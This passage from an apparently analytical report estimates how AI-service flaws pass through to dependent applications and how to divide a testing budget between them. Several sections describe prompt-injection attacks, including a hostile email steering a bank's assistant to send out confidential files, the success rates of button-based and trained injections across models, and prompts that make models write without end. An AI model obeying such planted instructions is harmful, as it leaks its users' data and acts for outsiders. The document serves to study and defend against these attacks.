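These gains are large for so few nodes, but vetting hundreds of packages is still a lot of work. Each of the top five packages reached between 20% and 25% of npm, so vetting all five would lower the average of 80 by only about one. Vetting a few providers may achieve more in the AI market, where one provider can serve most of the firms in a survey.

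The table counts trusted packages, not flaws or attacks, and the simulation assumes that vetting is perfect. Vetting must also be repeated as packages change. Zimmermann and colleagues found that one new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would together contain more than 100,000 changed lines of code. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 500 hours, or over 60 of the auditor's 100 days, to check one round of updates.

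Later research on npm supports the focus on hubs, with qualifications. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated malicious updates and tested pinning as a defence. Pinning inside 100 carefully chosen packages reduced the average spread by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass all their pinned versions on to the software that uses them. Developers who pinned only their own direct dependencies gained little, and in projects with at least 498 dependencies this could increase the risk.

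The hubs may also start out safer than the average package. *Node package manager's dependency network robustness* (2021) confirms that problems in a few packages could affect much of npm, but does not treat this as alarming, because serious communities with high standards often maintain those packages. Even a well-maintained package can be compromised if a maintainer's account is stolen, though. In 2018, an attacker used a stolen account to publish a malicious version of the popular package eslint-scope. In a survey of npm maintainers for *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021), respondents wanted warnings about sudden changes in who maintains a package, which counting links between packages would not reveal.

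Known flaws are concentrated too. According to *Original Sin of npm* (2026), about 21% of dependency packages contain 94% of the distinct vulnerabilities. But people look harder for flaws in popular packages, which may explain some of this concentration.

Package reach also exaggerates the danger from accidental flaws. *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (2023), a study of Java packages, argues that counting dependencies between whole packages greatly overestimates how many packages use the vulnerable code. This objection applies less to malicious packages, because npm can run their code during installation even if the application never uses it.

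A package's importance is also different from how much supporting it would help. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) makes this point about PageRank, which can find influential Python packages but cannot estimate how a change in their maintenance would affect the rest of the ecosystem. Another day of testing may do more good at a small service with no security team than at a hub with an excellent one.

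### Quarantining the hubs in a simulation

Wong and Tai (2026), in *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks*, tested hub protection against simulated malware on Barabási–Albert networks. At each step, a compromised node compromised each neighbour with probability 0.15 and recovered with probability 0.03. In the quarantine scenario, the most connected nodes could not be compromised.

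| Scenario | Long-run share of nodes compromised |
|---|---|
| No extra protection | About 95% |
| Top 5% of nodes quarantined | 60–70% |
| 30% of nodes hardened, 40% standard, 30% outdated | About 70% |
| Good antivirus and patching everywhere | 20–30% |

Quarantining 5% of the nodes did about as well as the mixed scenario, in which 30% of the nodes had strong protection. Quarantining 1% or 2% had almost no visible effect, while 3% delayed the outbreak. Wong and Tai take this as a sign of a threshold. However, they describe five quarantined nodes as 5%, which implies a network of only 100 nodes. The supposed threshold is therefore the difference between quarantining two nodes and three. They did not compare quarantining hubs with quarantining random nodes, so the benefit of targeting hubs is unknown.

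Hub protection failed to stop the outbreak because the malware was highly contagious. The ratio λ was 0.15/0.03 = 5, twenty times the value in Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's simulations. Good antivirus and patching lowered λ to 0.03/0.08 = 0.375 at every node and worked much better than the quarantine, although Wong and Tai did not estimate the cost of either defence. A literal quarantine would also make little sense for a shared AI service, because cutting it off from its customers would cause the outage they fear.

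### How an audit differs from a vaccine

An audit finds only some of a service's flaws. In the earlier case, 100 applications together have 10 expected failures a year. The shared service causes 2 of these, and each application's own mistakes cause another 0.08. Suppose testing the service takes as long as testing 15 applications.

| Share of risk removed | Failures prevented by testing the service | Failures prevented by testing 15 applications |
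|---|---|---|
| 100% in both places | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 40% at the service, 100% at the applications | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 40% in both places | 0.8 | 0.48 |

With these numbers, the service is the better choice as long as testing it is at least 60% as effective as testing the applications. If tests removed only 40% of the service's risk but all of the applications' risk, the applications would be the better choice. If tests were perfect in both places, or removed only 40% of the risk in both, the service would be better. Imperfect testing alone is therefore not a reason to avoid starting with hubs.

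Partial protection has a larger effect on contagion, because it may leave the network above its threshold. For the service with 100 two-way links and λ = 0.2, full protection would make a lasting outbreak impossible. If a test instead makes the service 40% harder to compromise, the largest eigenvalue falls from 10 to √60, or about 7.7, and the threshold rises only from 0.10 to 0.13, so an outbreak can still sustain itself. Preventing that would require making the service at least 75% harder to compromise.

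A test's value also depends on how it fails. An *all-or-nothing* vaccine protects some people completely and others not at all, while a *leaky* one lowers the risk at every exposure. Suppose each independent attack has a 10% chance of success, and a leaky test lowers it to 6%. An application that attackers try once gets the full 40% reduction in risk, but for a hub that they try 50 times, the chance of a successful attack falls only from 99.5% to 95.5%. If the test instead had a 40% chance of closing the only way in, the hub's risk would fall to about 60%. Many real flaws fit this all-or-nothing pattern, because a fix either stops the attack or does not. Defences against prompt injection are often closer to leaky, because an attacker can keep rewording a request.

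Xing, Zhang and colleagues studied this effect in *Leaky protection reveals three patterns in the relative advantages of vaccination strategies* (2026). They simulated an epidemic among 2,279 residents, based on a household survey, and gave a leaky vaccine to half the residents, chosen either at random or by how much contact they had with others. In the examples below, the vaccine was 80% effective at first.

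When each case caused about one new case at the start of the outbreak, vaccinating the most exposed people reduced total infections by 2.9 percentage points more than random vaccination. When each case caused three, it reduced them by 1.6 points less, because the most exposed people encountered the virus so often that many caught it anyway. In most settings, it still lowered the peak of the epidemic. The differences in total infections are small, and an auditor will rarely be able to test half of all nodes, so these results are a reason for caution about testing hubs first, but they don't justify choosing nodes at random.

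Protection also fades over time. The vaccine model in *Overcoming Non-Submodularity* (2024) gives immunity a fixed chance ε of failing at each step, so it survives τ steps with probability (1 − ε)^τ. If each update to a model has a 10% chance of undoing an audit's benefit, that benefit survives seven updates with probability 0.9⁷, or 48%. A test that initially removed 40% of the risk would then remove 19% on average. *Vaccination intervention on epidemic dynamics in networks* (2013) combines both weaknesses in one model, where vaccinated nodes can still catch the infection at a reduced rate and also lose their protection over time. Auditors therefore have reason to prefer retesting a hub after important updates to testing it once very thoroughly.

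Hubs may also take more effort to protect. *Generalized Network Dismantling* (2018) makes the effort of removing a node proportional to its degree, so strategies that rely on removing hubs require much more effort. This assumption fits audits poorly. Testing a model service probably takes longer than testing a shop's chatbot, but a service with 10,000 customers does not take 100 times as long to test as a similar one with 100.

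A node with few links can still cause great harm, as the hospital's assistant could with its access to patients' records. Similarly, Xing and colleagues found that vaccinating the most exposed people prevented fewer deaths than random vaccination in every setting, by up to 5.1 percentage points, because many of the older residents most likely to die had little contact with others.

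## What testing a service reveals about its applications

Protecting a shared service is worthwhile only if its flaws would otherwise reach the applications that depend on it. Testing the service cannot fully show whether they would, because each application gives the same model different text to read and allows it to take different actions.

### Inherited, local and combined flaws

An *inherited* flaw comes with the service. If a hosting error at the provider lets one customer see another's traffic, it affects the hospital, the bank and the shop, however careful their developers were. One test at the provider can find the error for all three. A *local* flaw is the application developer's mistake, such as giving the hospital's assistant access to every patient's record, and testing the service won't find it.

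A *combined* flaw depends on both the service and the application. Suppose a model sometimes follows hostile instructions in the text it reads. In a tool that only summarises documents, the worst result is a bad summary. But if the bank uses the same model for an assistant that reads customers' emails and can also send them, an outsider could write an email that makes the assistant send out confidential files. A test of the model would reveal the weakness, and a review of the application would show that it can send email, but the danger becomes clear only when someone puts the two findings together. The provider could reduce the danger by making the model more resistant, and the bank could remove it by taking away the assistant's permission to send email.

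Gu and colleagues report that on the three platforms they scanned, requests from different users may run in the same copy of an application, and each developer is responsible for deleting temporary files between sessions. If a developer forgets, a malicious user can leave behind a file that affects the next user.

The scan found signs of all three kinds of flaw. The outdated toolkits were inherited flaws, and the possible credential leaks through public logs were combined ones. The scan also flagged 1,442 possible local flaws, where an application failed to check its users' input properly. These counts are weak evidence of how common each kind is, because a scanner can read a version number much more easily than it can recognise a coding mistake.

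### How safeguards change the pass-through rate

An attack on the bank's email assistant succeeds only if the model follows the hostile instructions, the application has permission to send the email, the filter misses it, and the employee who checks outgoing mail approves it. Suppose the model follows the instructions half the time, the filter catches 60% of the resulting emails, and the employee approves a quarter of the rest.

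| Safeguards | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 99.9% |
| Filter | 20% | 89% |
| Filter and human approval | 5% | 40% |
| No permission to send email | 0% | 0% |

The filter and the employee together cut the success rate per attempt by 90%, but an attacker who can try ten times still has a 40% chance of succeeding. Removing the permission stops this attack completely but also disables a useful feature.

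The calculation also assumes that the employee spots the emails the filter missed as reliably as any others. An attack disguised as routine business could get past both. If the employee approved half of what the filter missed, an attacker would have a 10% chance of succeeding on a single attempt and a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

These figures are invented, and a real safeguard may do almost nothing until it is very strict. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, tested a limit on the length of a model's answers as a defence against prompts that make it write almost endlessly. They ran a small model on a server with four consumer graphics cards and sent it ten such prompts a minute. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the server slowed almost as much as with no special limit, and at 256 tokens it still slowed significantly. Only a limit of 128 tokens, roughly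 100 words, kept it stable.

Li and colleagues consider such a low limit impractical. It would probably be impractical for the hospital's summaries, but the shop's chatbot could answer most questions about orders in 100 words. A limit in the chatbot alone would not protect the service, though, because an attacker could send the same prompts through another customer's application.

### The same model in different applications

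Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the application come closest to measuring pass-through rates. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write prompt injections, first against weaker models and then stronger ones. They then used it in AgentDojo, a benchmark where an agent carries out tasks in simulated applications and reads text that may contain an injection. An attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted.

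| Simulated application | GPT-5.6-Terra, one attempt | GPT-5.6-Terra, ten attempts | GPT-5.6-Luna, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 3.4% | 17.7% | 61.6% |
| Banking | 5.5% | 26.4% | 83.3% |
| Travel | 8.1% | 36.4% | 84.3% |
| Slack | 57.1% | 91.4% | 100% |
| All four | 10.4% | 29.9% | 72.5% |

Within ten attempts, both models were safest in Workspace, which simulates office software, and most vulnerable in Slack, a workplace chat service. Luna was weaker than Terra in every row, yet it resisted attacks in Workspace more often than Terra did in Slack. An auditor who knew only Terra's overall attack success rate of 29.9% would underestimate its rate in Slack by a factor of three. However, the users' tasks and the attackers' goals also differed between the four settings, so the comparison does not show which features make an application safer.

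The results for ten attempts suggest that success depends heavily on the task. If every test had the same 10.4% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed in 67% of tests, more than twice the actual figure. Even within Workspace, the same calculation gives 29%, compared with an actual 17.7%. So the attacker succeeded repeatedly on some tasks and never on most others. An auditor would probably learn more from attacking many different tasks than from attacking a few tasks many times.

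Smaller changes to what an agent sees can matter as much as a change of application. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested agents on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn. They used text that another user could have written to try to persuade the agent to click on something, and counted the attack as successful if the agent clicked.

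In one experiment, researchers kept the email task and the 35 persuasive texts the same and changed only what the agent could click. Attacks using buttons succeeded 46% of the time with two models and 66% with a third, while attacks using ordinary links succeeded only 6% to 9% of the time. A developer might therefore prevent many attacks, without changing the model, by removing buttons from other people's text before the agent reads it.

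The position of the text also affected how often attacks succeeded. On the copy of LinkedIn, attacks on three open models succeeded 52% of the time in a person's "About" section and 4% of the time in a random post. The agent's task was to check that person's profile, so the "About" section was more relevant. On the copy of Google Calendar, rewording the attacks slightly to mention the agent's task raised the average success rate across six models from 3.3% to 18.6%. Korgul and colleagues warn against generalising from this small sample.

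A click is also only the first step of an attack. Whether it leads to harm depends on what the agent can do next, so the benchmark's success rates are not complete pass-through rates.

### Where researchers find flaws

Counts of known flaws may not show how an auditor should divide the work. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers 529 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects that developers use to build language-model systems.

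| Layer | Projects | Vulnerabilities | Share | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 9 | 38 | 7.2% | 4.2 |
| Model | 31 | 226 | 42.7% | 7.3 |
| Application | 37 | 266 | 50.3% | 7.2 |

The application layer has the largest share of vulnerabilities mainly because it contains more projects. The average project in the model layer has just as many known vulnerabilities as the average project in the application layer. (The vulnerabilities add up to 530 because the published figure for the application layer is one higher than the sum of its parts.)

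More importantly, these layers do not correspond to shared services and dependent applications. The "model" layer covers flaws in software for training, running and monitoring models, but not flaws in hosted models such as Claude. More than half of its vulnerabilities are in logging and operations tools. The "application" layer includes widely used building blocks such as LangChain, a toolkit for agents. An application that uses LangChain inherits its flaws, so the 50.3% does not estimate the share of flaws that the hospital's or the bank's own developers would create.

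The counts also reflect where people looked. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities (348) came from huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software. A single discovery effort can also find many flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one release of the machine-learning toolkit TensorFlow fixed 117 low-severity flaws.

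Wang and colleagues classify 431 of the flaws they collected (81.5%) as traditional, meaning familiar from other software, such as those that let an outsider read files or skip a permission check. Another 24 (4.5%) are combined flaws, where software used a model's output without checking it. In 11 of these the output could run as code, and in five it could alter a database query. A developer can fix such a flaw by checking the output, even if the model remains easy to manipulate. An auditor who tested applications only with hostile prompts would miss most of the flaws in this collection.

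Wang and colleagues also searched the internet for public installations of 21 of the projects. Of the 63,243 that responded, 28,870 (45.6%) appeared to have at least one flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. The researchers inferred this from version numbers and did not try to exploit the flaws. Three products account for 91.6% of the vulnerable installations: Ollama (which runs models on a user's own machine), Open WebUI (a chat page), and Dify (a tool for building AI applications). About 66% of their installations were vulnerable, compared with about 10% for the other 18 projects.

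Even an unbiased count of flaws would not show where the harm comes from. Suppose an auditor finds ten flaws, nine in separate applications and one in a service with 100 dependents. The service has only 10% of the flaws, but its share of the exploitable applications depends on the pass-through rate. At a rate of 0.2, the service flaw makes 20 applications exploitable, or 69% of the total of 29. At a rate of 0.05, it makes five exploitable, or 36% of the total of 14.

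### Attacks that work on several models

If an attack works on several models, a flaw found in one service may also exist in competing services, and a backup provider offers less protection.

Korgul and colleagues tried the same 630 combinations of task and injection on six models. They define transfer as the share of successful attacks on one model that also succeed on another. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 transferred in 82.5% of cases on average, while those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 transferred in 39.1%. The published percentages imply these counts for GPT-5, which had 80 successful attacks against it:

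| Other model | Successful attacks | Also worked on GPT-5 | Transfer from GPT-5 | Transfer to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 72 | 90.0% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 63 | 78.8% | 32.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 65 | 81.2% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 71 | 88.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 59 | 73.8% | 56.7% |

Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop attacks against the most robust model and expect them to work on weaker ones. But much of the asymmetry in transfer rates arises because fewer attacks worked on GPT-5 (80) than on DeepSeek-R1 (273). The 71 attacks that worked on both models make up 89% of the GPT-5 total but only 26% of the DeepSeek-R1 total. Even if all 80 had worked on DeepSeek-R1, only 29.3% of the attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 would have worked on GPT-5.

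The models tend to fail on the same attacks. If success on one model were unrelated to success on another, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 would have shared about 35 successful attacks instead of 71, and GPT-5 and Claude about 16 instead of 72. Part of the common cause was the design of the web page, since 77 of the 80 successful attacks on GPT-5 used buttons, which worked better on every model. The overlap therefore need not mean that the models share an internal flaw. The page design would stay the same if the application switched to another provider.

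Li and colleagues found much less transfer with their prompts, which were designed to produce endless answers. They created the prompts for a small Llama model tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The answers stayed below 800 tokens on other Llama models, as did most answers on four unrelated models. On models tuned on the same DeepSeek data, the answers often passed 4,096 tokens. The two studies are compatible because Korgul and colleagues used persuasive English that any of the models could understand, while Li and colleagues used strings of 20 tokens fitted to one model.

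A particular prompt's failure to transfer is weak reassurance. When Li and colleagues repeated their search for each model, they obtained very long answers from all eight models they tried. They estimated the cost for three of these models at about 2 to 44 cents.

Yin and colleagues found a similar result for prompt injection. Their attacker, whose training ended with GPT-5.6-Terra, wrote new injections for six models it had never faced. It succeeded within ten attempts in 21.8% of tests on Gemini-3.6-flash, 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna and 95.4% on DeepSeek-v4-flash. These rates cover every test, so they are not comparable with the 82.5% in the TRAP benchmark, which covers only attacks that had already worked on GPT-5.

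A standard injection with fixed wording never worked on five of the six models. It worked in 3.6% of tests on the sixth, a version of Qwen specially trained to resist injections, but the trained attacker succeeded against that model in 87.1% of tests within ten attempts. An auditor who used only the standard injection would have given all six models a good result.

### When developers adapt the model

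A provider's fix may not survive in an application whose developer *fine-tunes* the model, that is, trains it further on other data. Hopkins and colleagues studied this problem for fairness rather than security. In their mathematical model, a provider trains a base model so that its output barely depends on one attribute, such as a person's sex. A developer then keeps the features that the model has learned to detect but gives them new weights, r. The developer also wants the output not to depend on a second attribute. Hopkins and colleagues prove that

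(ε_v / ε_p) × C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v × C₆

Here ε_p is the base model's remaining dependence on the first attribute, and ε_v is the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model's dependence on the second attribute is η_v, ‖r‖ is the overall size of the new weights, and C₅ and C₆ are factors that depend on the details of the models.

To undo the provider's work, the developer has to make ε_v much larger than ε_p. The left side of the inequality shows that this requires large weights. The right side shows that large weights come with a large η_v, which means the developer does worse on the second goal. Fine-tuning can therefore undo an upstream constraint, but the inequality does not show how much worse the developer does on the second goal as a result, because C₆ itself depends on the new weights.

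Hopkins and colleagues also trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell water birds from land birds without relying on the background. Stronger fairness constraints on the base model left developers with a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness after fine-tuning. The provider's choice of constraint affected this trade-off more than the developer's choice did.

This gives an auditor a reason to retest a model after fine-tuning, though none of it tests security. If a provider trains a model to ignore hidden instructions and the bank then fine-tunes it on loan documents, the bank should not assume that the model still ignores them. Fixes outside the model are safer in this respect, because fine-tuning cannot reactivate a stolen key that the provider has cancelled.

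Fine-tuning can also introduce a flaw. ThinkTrap suggests, based on the pattern of transfer, that the tendency to write endlessly arose when developers tuned the models on DeepSeek's answers. If so, a test of the original Llama model might have missed it. However, the other Llama models in the comparison were much larger, so size may explain part of the difference.

Hopkins and colleagues point out that a developer may also be unable to reverse a change made upstream. If a provider's security update makes the bank's tool misread loan documents, the bank may find no adjustment that restores the old behaviour. It then has a reason to stay on the old version for as long as the provider allows.

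### How a fix reaches the applications

An update to a hosted model reaches every customer at once, except those who chose to stay on an older version, but it may reduce a flaw without removing it. Yin and colleagues further trained their attacker against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, and it then succeeded within ten attempts in 82.3% of tests. Meta reported that the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, resisted prompt injection better, but the same attacker, with no more training, still succeeded within ten attempts in 73.9% of tests. The single-attempt success rate fell more, from 61.9% to 45.4%.

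Developers who run their own copy of a model have to learn that a new version exists, download it, repeat any fine-tuning and test the result.

Software libraries also often stay out of date. Liu and colleagues examined the public code of 52 open language models, 33 of which listed the packages they needed. In 25 of those 33 (75.8%), the list allowed at least one package version with a known flaw. The flaws affected 19.8% of the entries that pinned an exact version and 28.5% of those that allowed a range.

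This doesn't show that ranges are riskier than pins, because a new installation from a range normally uses the newest version allowed, which may already contain the fix. Liu and colleagues also didn't check whether each project used the flawed part of a package, so their figures measure exposure rather than successful attacks.

When projects updated a flawed package, half of the updates came within 11 days of the fixed version's release, and the slowest took 502 days. The 11-day median understates how long projects in general take to patch, because it leaves out flaws that nobody fixed. Only nine of the 52 projects had accepted any security-related changes that the researchers could identify. For 28% of the flaws, the package's maintainers released a fix only after the flaw had become public, with a median delay of 25 days.

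An auditor should find out how applications use a component before counting them as protected by a fix. Suppose a flaw in a model affects 100 applications, of which 60 call the provider's newest hosted version, 25 call a specific older version and 15 run their own copies. If the provider repairs only the newest hosted version, the fix immediately protects 60 applications. The other 40 remain vulnerable until their developers act, and by then attackers may have learned what to look for from the announcement of the fix.

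## Dividing a fixed testing budget

An auditor who has estimated how likely flaws are and how often they pass through can turn those estimates into a schedule. No established rule exists for dividing audit effort between shared AI services and their applications, so the rule below is this report's own illustration. Its curves come from older research on software testing, and its numbers are invented.

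### Where the next day should go

Suppose the service has a serious flaw with probability p, and each application has one of its own with probability q. Each day of testing removes a fixed share of whatever risk is left, so later days achieve less than earlier ones. After x days on the service and y days on an application, the probabilities that a flaw remains are

P = p·exp(−ax)

Q = q·exp(−by)

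The rates a and b measure how fast testing reduces risk in the service and in an application. At a = 0.02, a day of testing removes about 2% of the service's remaining risk, and at b = 0.2, a day removes about 18% of an application's.

An attacker can harm an application through its own flaw (probability Q) or through a service flaw that gets past its safeguards (probability tP, where t is the pass-through rate). Adding the two double-counts the cases in which both routes are open. If the flaws are independent, those cases have probability tPQ, so the expected loss per application is

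L(Q + tP − tPQ)

where L is the loss when an attacker succeeds. With n equal applications, the marginal value of a day on the service is n·L·a·tP(1 − Q). The factor 1 − Q appears because closing the route through the service does nothing for an application that the attacker can enter anyway. The marginal value of a day on one application is L·b·Q(1 − tP).

Each day should go wherever its marginal value is higher. The two are equal when

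n·a·tP/(1 − tP) = b·Q/(1 − Q)

Both fractions are odds, the probability that a route is open divided by the probability that it is closed. Testing the service lowers the left side, and testing the applications lowers the right. The auditor should therefore test the side with the higher odds until the two are equal, then divide the remaining days to keep them equal.

### One service, 100 applications and 100 days

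In this example, L = 1, p = 0.2, q = 0.3, t = 0.5, a = 0.02 and b = 0.2. Since L is 1, the expected loss equals the expected number of applications harmed.

Before any testing, the left side is n × 0.02 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.0022 per dependent, and the right side is 0.2 × 0.3/0.7 = 0.0857. The first day is therefore better spent on the service if it has at least about 39 dependents. If the alternative is a whole day on a single application, the threshold falls to 36, because the later hours of that day achieve less than the first. With 100 dependents, roughly the first 44 days go to the service, and most of the effort after that goes to the applications.

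| Plan for the 100 days | Loss at t = 0.1 | Loss at t = 0.5 | Loss at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 31.4 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| All on applications | 26.1 | 32.1 | 39.6 |
| 51 on the service, 49 spread over applications | 27.7 | 29.8 | 32.4 |
| All on the service | 30.2 | 30.9 | 31.9 |

At t = 0.5, the best plan gives the service about 51 days and each application about half a day. The exact division hardly matters, since any plan that gives the service 30 to 70 days has a loss within about 0.3 of the lowest.

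The pass-through rate matters more. With these numbers, the service should get no days unless t is above about 0.16, and it should get about 82 days if t = 1. An auditor will rarely know t well, given that Yin and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded against one model in 18% to 91% of tests, depending on the simulated application.

Even the best plan leaves most of the risk in place. About 27 of the 29.8 failures still expected under that plan come from the applications' own flaws, because half a day of testing removes less than a tenth of an application's own risk.

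### Testing modules and setting budgets

Software engineers have long used the same curve. In Goel and Okumoto's 1979 model of software reliability, the expected number of undiscovered faults falls exponentially with testing time. In 1990, Ohtera and Yamada used models of this kind to divide a fixed amount of testing among a program's modules so that as few faults as possible remained. Their solution also equalises marginal values, and it may give no testing to a module that starts with few faults or whose faults are slow to find. The illustration above adds the number of dependents and the pass-through rate, which a count of remaining faults leaves out.

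The Gordon-Loeb model, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, covers how much a firm should spend on protecting one set of information, not how to divide a fixed budget. The firm keeps spending until another dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. For the two families of curves Gordon and Loeb studied, which relate spending to the probability of a breach, the best amount is never more than 1/e, about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect without any spending.

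The exponential curve has the same limit. If a day of testing costs c, the expected loss after y days plus the cost of testing is qL·exp(−by) + cy. This total is smallest at y = ln(u)/b days, where u = bqL/c is the value of the first day divided by its cost. Spending is then ln(u)/u of the original expected loss, which reaches its maximum of 1/e at u = e. For example, if a day costs $1,000 and a breach costs $100,000, an application with q = 0.3 and b = 0.2 has u = 6. The best amount of testing is about nine days, which costs 30% of the original expected loss of $30,000. If a breach cost less than about $16,700, the application would not be worth testing.

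If the 100 days are divided in the best way, one more day would prevent about 0.052 failures, wherever the auditor spent it. At $100,000 per failure, that day would be worth about $5,200 and cost $1,000, so the auditor should ask for more days.

### Short visits, large losses and hidden dependencies

Half a day per application is unrealistic if a tester first needs half a day to get accounts, read documentation and set up tools. The 49 days on applications would then achieve nothing, and the expected loss would be 32.5, higher than if the whole budget went to the service. With this set-up time, the best visit lasts about 2.6 days. The expected loss is lowest, at 30.6, when the auditor spends about 66 days on the service and visits only 13 applications. A minimum visit length therefore favours the service and makes the choice of applications important.

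Unequal losses matter even more. Suppose ten of the 100 applications each have a loss of 10 instead of 1, perhaps because they handle patients' records. Ignoring set-up time, the best plan gives each of those ten about 6.5 days, the service 35 days and the other 90 applications nothing. The expected loss falls from 70.3 without testing to 42.9. An auditor who treated all 100 applications alike and used the 51/49 division would reduce it only to 56.7. In this example, finding out which applications could cause the most harm helps far more than fine-tuning the service's share.

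The auditor should also reserve some days for dependencies that nobody has mapped. Leaving ten days unused would raise the expected loss in the original example by about 0.5. If no new dependency turns up, the auditor can spend the reserved days on the original targets at the end. The formula depends only on the total time spent in each place, so the only drawback would be later repairs. If the auditor discovers a gateway that all 100 applications use, with the same p, t and a as the service, ten days of testing there would prevent about 1.3 failures.

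### Sampling applications by type

An auditor who can test only some of the applications has to learn about the rest from that sample. A simple random sample would mostly contain the most common type, so statisticians divide the population into groups and sample each separately. Under a rule Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, the number sampled from each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by how much its members vary.

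When the goal is to estimate losses, that variation includes differences in the size of the loss. Suppose the auditor has time for 20 application visits, each taking the same amount of time, and starts with these guesses.

| Type | Number | Guessed share with a flaw | Loss per flaw | Size × variation | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support chatbots | 70 | 10% | 1 | 21 | 3 |
| Document tools | 20 | 30% | 5 | 46 | 7 |
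| Agents that can send email | 10 | 50% | 20 | 100 | 10 |

The variation is L√(r(1 − r)), where r is the guessed share of systems with a flaw. The rule would give the email agents 12 of the 20 visits, but there are only ten email agents, so the auditor visits them all and divides the other ten visits among the remaining types. A sample proportional to the number of systems of each type would include 14 chatbots and only two email agents.

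Small samples are weak evidence of safety. If tests find no flaw in ten randomly chosen members of a large group, up to about 26% of the group could still have one, at the 95% confidence level. This assumes that the tests never miss a flaw, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Sampling by type helps most when applications of one type have a common origin. If 70 chatbots come from the same template, a flaw in the template affects all of them, and testing one chatbot may reveal it. The auditor should then treat the template as another shared component with 70 dependents and give it its own share of the testing days.

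### Moving effort as findings arrive

The formula gives a plan for the first day, but findings should change it. Suppose testers discover the service's flaw on day 20 and the provider repairs it everywhere. If the service could have only one flaw, it now needs no more testing. Moving the remaining 80 days to the applications would reduce the expected loss to 25.6, compared with 27.2 under the original schedule. If the testers instead find nothing in 51 days, the chance that a flaw remains is 8.3%. (The formula's value, 7.2%, is lower because it also covers the audits in which testers find and remove the flaw.)

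Finding flaws in a service can also be a reason to keep testing it. Suppose an auditor expects two flaws in a service but is very unsure of the number, and testing catches each flaw with probability one half. Under a standard statistical model, in which the expected number follows an exponential distribution, the auditor should expect half a flaw to remain after finding none, and 2.5 to remain after finding four. The estimate is higher after four findings because they suggest careless development, which outweighs the effect of removing those four flaws.

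Survey statisticians use *adaptive sampling* when a trait is rare and tends to cluster. In the version Steven Thompson described in 1990, a surveyor who finds the trait in one unit then examines its neighbours. An auditor who finds that one shop's chatbot issues unjustified refunds could check other chatbots from the same vendor next. *Bandit* algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, shift effort towards options that have worked well but keep trying the others, because a good option can do badly at first by chance.

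Some recent testing tools have explicit budget rules. Qian, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *CSNAKE*, describe one for distributed databases and similar software. Their tool looks for failures that sustain themselves, as when an overloaded server causes retries that overload it further. It introduces an artificial delay or error while one of the system's own tests is running, records which other faults follow, and joins the results of separate tests into loops. One of the systems, HDFS, has tens of millions of possible combinations of fault and test, so the tool can try only a tiny fraction. It allows four tests per possible fault, in three phases:

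- The first 25% of the budget tries every fault once and groups those with similar effects.
- The next 50% goes to the groups in equal shares, however many faults each contains.
- The last 25% favours groups whose effects varied from test to test. Every group keeps a small minimum weight.

If a group runs out of tests, the tool transfers its unused budget to other groups.

Qian and colleagues found 15 new failures in five systems: six after the first phase, five after the second and four after the third. Developers have confirmed five and fixed two. With the same number of tests, random choice found seven of the 15, but none of the four that required the third phase. This favours following up early results. However, the list includes only failures that the three-phase rule found, so it would omit any that only random choice found.

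Checking the tool's reports also takes time. The tool produced 121 groups of suspected failures, of which 17 were real, counting two that appeared in two versions of HDFS. Limiting the search to loops with at most one delay cut the number of groups to 54 and missed only one real failure.

*Hound* (Mueller, 2025) uses a simpler rule for an AI system that audits code. The system first scans about 90% of the code, then investigates the flaws that seem most likely, giving priority to places where much money is at risk or where the code seems to contradict its developers' assumptions. Mueller tested the system on five projects involving *smart contracts*, programs that hold and move digital assets.

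| | Hound | Simpler AI analyser |
|---|---|---|
| Reported flaws | 369 | 76 |
| Real flaws among them | 34 | 9 |
| Share of the 109 known flaws found | 31.2% | 8.3% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 9.2% | 11.8% |

If a person needs 15 minutes to check each report, checking Hound's reports would take about 11.5 working days and checking the simpler system's would take 2.4. The time per real flaw would be similar, at 2.7 and 2.1 hours. Hound also keeps a map of the code and a record of its suspicions. Mueller did not test the budget rule separately from these features, so the rule's contribution is unknown. A 90% sweep is practical only where each visit takes little time. With half a day of set-up each, visiting 90 applications would use 45 of the auditor's 100 days before any testing began.

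In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to shared AI services. They tested AI agents that could use 914 tools across 30 simulated services, looking for harmless requests that lead to harm, such as an agent emailing a confidential report to an outsider. When a request leads to harm, their system keeps the steps that caused it and replaces other tools around them. When a request doesn't lead to harm, the system identifies what blocked the agent and rebuilds the earlier steps.

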